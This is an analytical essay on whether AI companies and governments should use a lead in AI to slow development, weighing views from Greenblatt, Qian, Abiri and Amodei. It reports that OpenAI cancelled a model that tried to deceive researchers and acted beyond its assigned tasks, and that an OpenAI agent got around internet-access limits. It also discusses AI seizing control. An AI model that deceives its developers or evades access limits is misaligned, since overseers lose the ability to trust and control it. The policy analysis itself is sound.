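If a company has to pause only when its lead is significant, it has no duty to pause when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Suppose three companies are each a month apart. The leader could reasonably decide that one month isn't significant, and if all three had the same rule, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The rule would work better if it stated the required lead in months and had someone outside the company measure it.

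Anthropic can still slow down when its policy doesn't require it to. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks from November. It wanted to improve the model's *alignment*, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend, and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work, so it gains more than it would from the delay alone.

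Security work can return some of the lead it uses. Suppose rivals catch up at a rate of 2 a year and theft accounts for a quarter of that rate. Halving the risk of theft would lengthen the expected lead from six months to almost seven, so the six-week delay would use 42 days of lead and return about 26.

### Whether a few months would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a short lead would improve safety much. He guesses that if Anthropic were three months ahead when it built very powerful AI, the chance of AI systems seizing control from people would still be about 20%. He thinks a well-used lead of two or three years would make the risk substantially lower, but he doesn't expect any company to have such a lead.

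These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check them against past cases, though the reasoning behind them is easier to assess. Greenblatt doesn't think current methods would control AI far more capable than people, so developers would have to invent better ones, probably with AI's help. Three months may be enough to run more tests and fix the faults, but inventing and checking a new method could take years.

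He suggests that a leader with more computing power could also use only as much as its rival to make models more capable, and use the rest for safety. With 11 times as much computing power as China, the United States could match China using one eleventh of its total. Greenblatt warns that this might not gain much time once AI is doing the research, because progress could be very fast even on a fraction of the chips. It would also fail if China stole the finished models.

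Some politicians conclude that slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the risk is as high as Greenblatt thinks, proposing a ban is an understandable response to a delay of six weeks. But a ban in one country would reach Amodei's limit much sooner than a slowdown would.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

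Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in December 2026 that Americans will never feel far enough ahead to slow down. People in Washington told her that stricter chip controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but when she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that in practice the answer is always a larger lead.

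Qian attributes this to anxiety more than to measurements. Tests keep showing China months behind, so people point to its other strengths, such as its engineers or electricity supply. She argues that these would matter little during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but doesn't have enough advanced chips to use the extra power for AI training. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

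Her criticism is strongest against people who say they will support pacing once the lead is big enough. It is weaker against Amodei's limit, which requires no minimum lead. A country seven months ahead can slow down by three months now and keep a four-month lead, without waiting until it is two years ahead.

Governments and companies could also agree in advance on how much of a lead to use for going slower. They might decide, for example, to use half of any lead beyond the first four months, as measured by an independent body. A seven-month lead would then allow a delay of six weeks, the minimum that Anthropic chose. A written rule wouldn't remove the anxiety Qian describes, but officials who wanted a larger lead would have to argue openly for changing the number.

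### Whether leads are too short to protect

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he thinks a country that gives up safeguards for speed accepts a lasting danger for a short-lived advantage.

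The figures are weaker evidence than they look. At that rate, the gap would have closed about four months later, but American models were still months ahead in late 2026. A gap in test scores can also shrink because the leading models have few questions left to get right, and a gap that shrinks for that reason is a poor measure of how long the follower needs to catch up.

A serious objection to the argument itself is that a short lead can be worth a lot if the leader can use it to gain something lasting, as premise 4 says. A country that expected AI to start improving itself explosively might think that even two months could decide the race. Abiri would answer that dropping safeguards is most dangerous in this situation, because the country might win with a system it couldn't control.

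He also argues that good rules often slow development only a little, which strengthens his case. A safeguard that slows development by 5% for a year uses only 18 days of lead. Even a country that cares only about staying ahead should accept that delay if the safeguard prevents one accident that would have stopped work for a month. Safeguards that slow development much more are harder to justify this way, because a rule that halved the pace for a year would use six months of lead.

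Abiri's argument therefore supports keeping safeguards more than it supports slowing down unilaterally. If leads are too short to be worth racing for, they are also too short to give the leader much time for safety work. A longer slowdown would need rivals to take part, or at least to depend on copying the leader for their own progress.

### Whether slowing down hands over the advantage

President Trump objected to calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

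This is partly right, because if China keeps its pace, every month of American delay brings it a month closer. A slowdown may also last longer than its supporters intend, since laws are easier to pass than to repeal. And a rival that has hidden some of its progress may be closer than it appears.

The objection doesn't show that a slowdown shorter than the lead would let China win. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead would have to consist of, and how long it would have to last, to produce military dominance. Trump's slogan assumes that there is a single prize and that whoever is ahead at the time will win it.

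If that were true, the United States would lose nothing from a three-month delay if its lead was seven months, but everything if the lead turned out to be two months. People who share Trump's view therefore have good reason to want better measurements of the lead and a slowdown that the government can end quickly if China gets closer than expected.

Some critics think the companies hope to gain from a slowdown. Freedom Bunker quotes a commenter who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then asking the government to hold back its competitors. A compulsory wait for everyone would help preserve the current ranking of American companies, but if Anthropic were behind, that would help keep it behind. The critics' suspicion is a better argument for letting outsiders check why a company has slowed down than for refusing to slow down.

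In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a leading company has more influence over how others behave, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that races to build a lead so that it can slow down later may push its rivals to go faster in the meantime. By the time it is ready to slow down, its lead could be smaller than it expected.

### What OpenAI gave up with GPT-6.1 Astra

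OpenAI made a sacrifice of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

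On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got a better model 17 to 47 days later than planned. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra sales the improvement would have brought and whatever it would have learned from users.

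Cancelling a release need not slow research. Elon Musk made this point in response to Amodei's essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI kept everything it had learned from building GPT-6.1, and the short gap before GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI reused much of that work.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in late September, after one of its agents got around limits on internet access. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause lasted less than eight weeks, but it probably used up more of OpenAI's lead than the cancelled release did, because it stopped some of the work on later models.

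The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. It scored 5.2 points more on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. InfoCity's Russian-language report, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), adds that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier, by 5.5% on the same test.

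Other companies used the interval to release models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, then two months old, on one general index. For about two weeks, OpenAI's best public model was barely ahead of a Chinese one on that index.

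By early December there was little sign that OpenAI had lost its position because of the cancellation. Google and Moonshot would probably have released their models anyway, and OpenAI was again claiming the best score on at least one important test. It is harder to say where the company would have stood if it had released GPT-6.1 in October and trained without a pause. Anthropic was also holding back some of its work, so OpenAI faced less pressure than it would have if its rivals had all been going at full speed.

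The safety benefit is less clear than the drawback. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and the company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Higher scores on professional tasks don't show whether the model stays within its instructions, the concern that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. A useful test would give both models the same tasks and count how often each exceeds its permissions.
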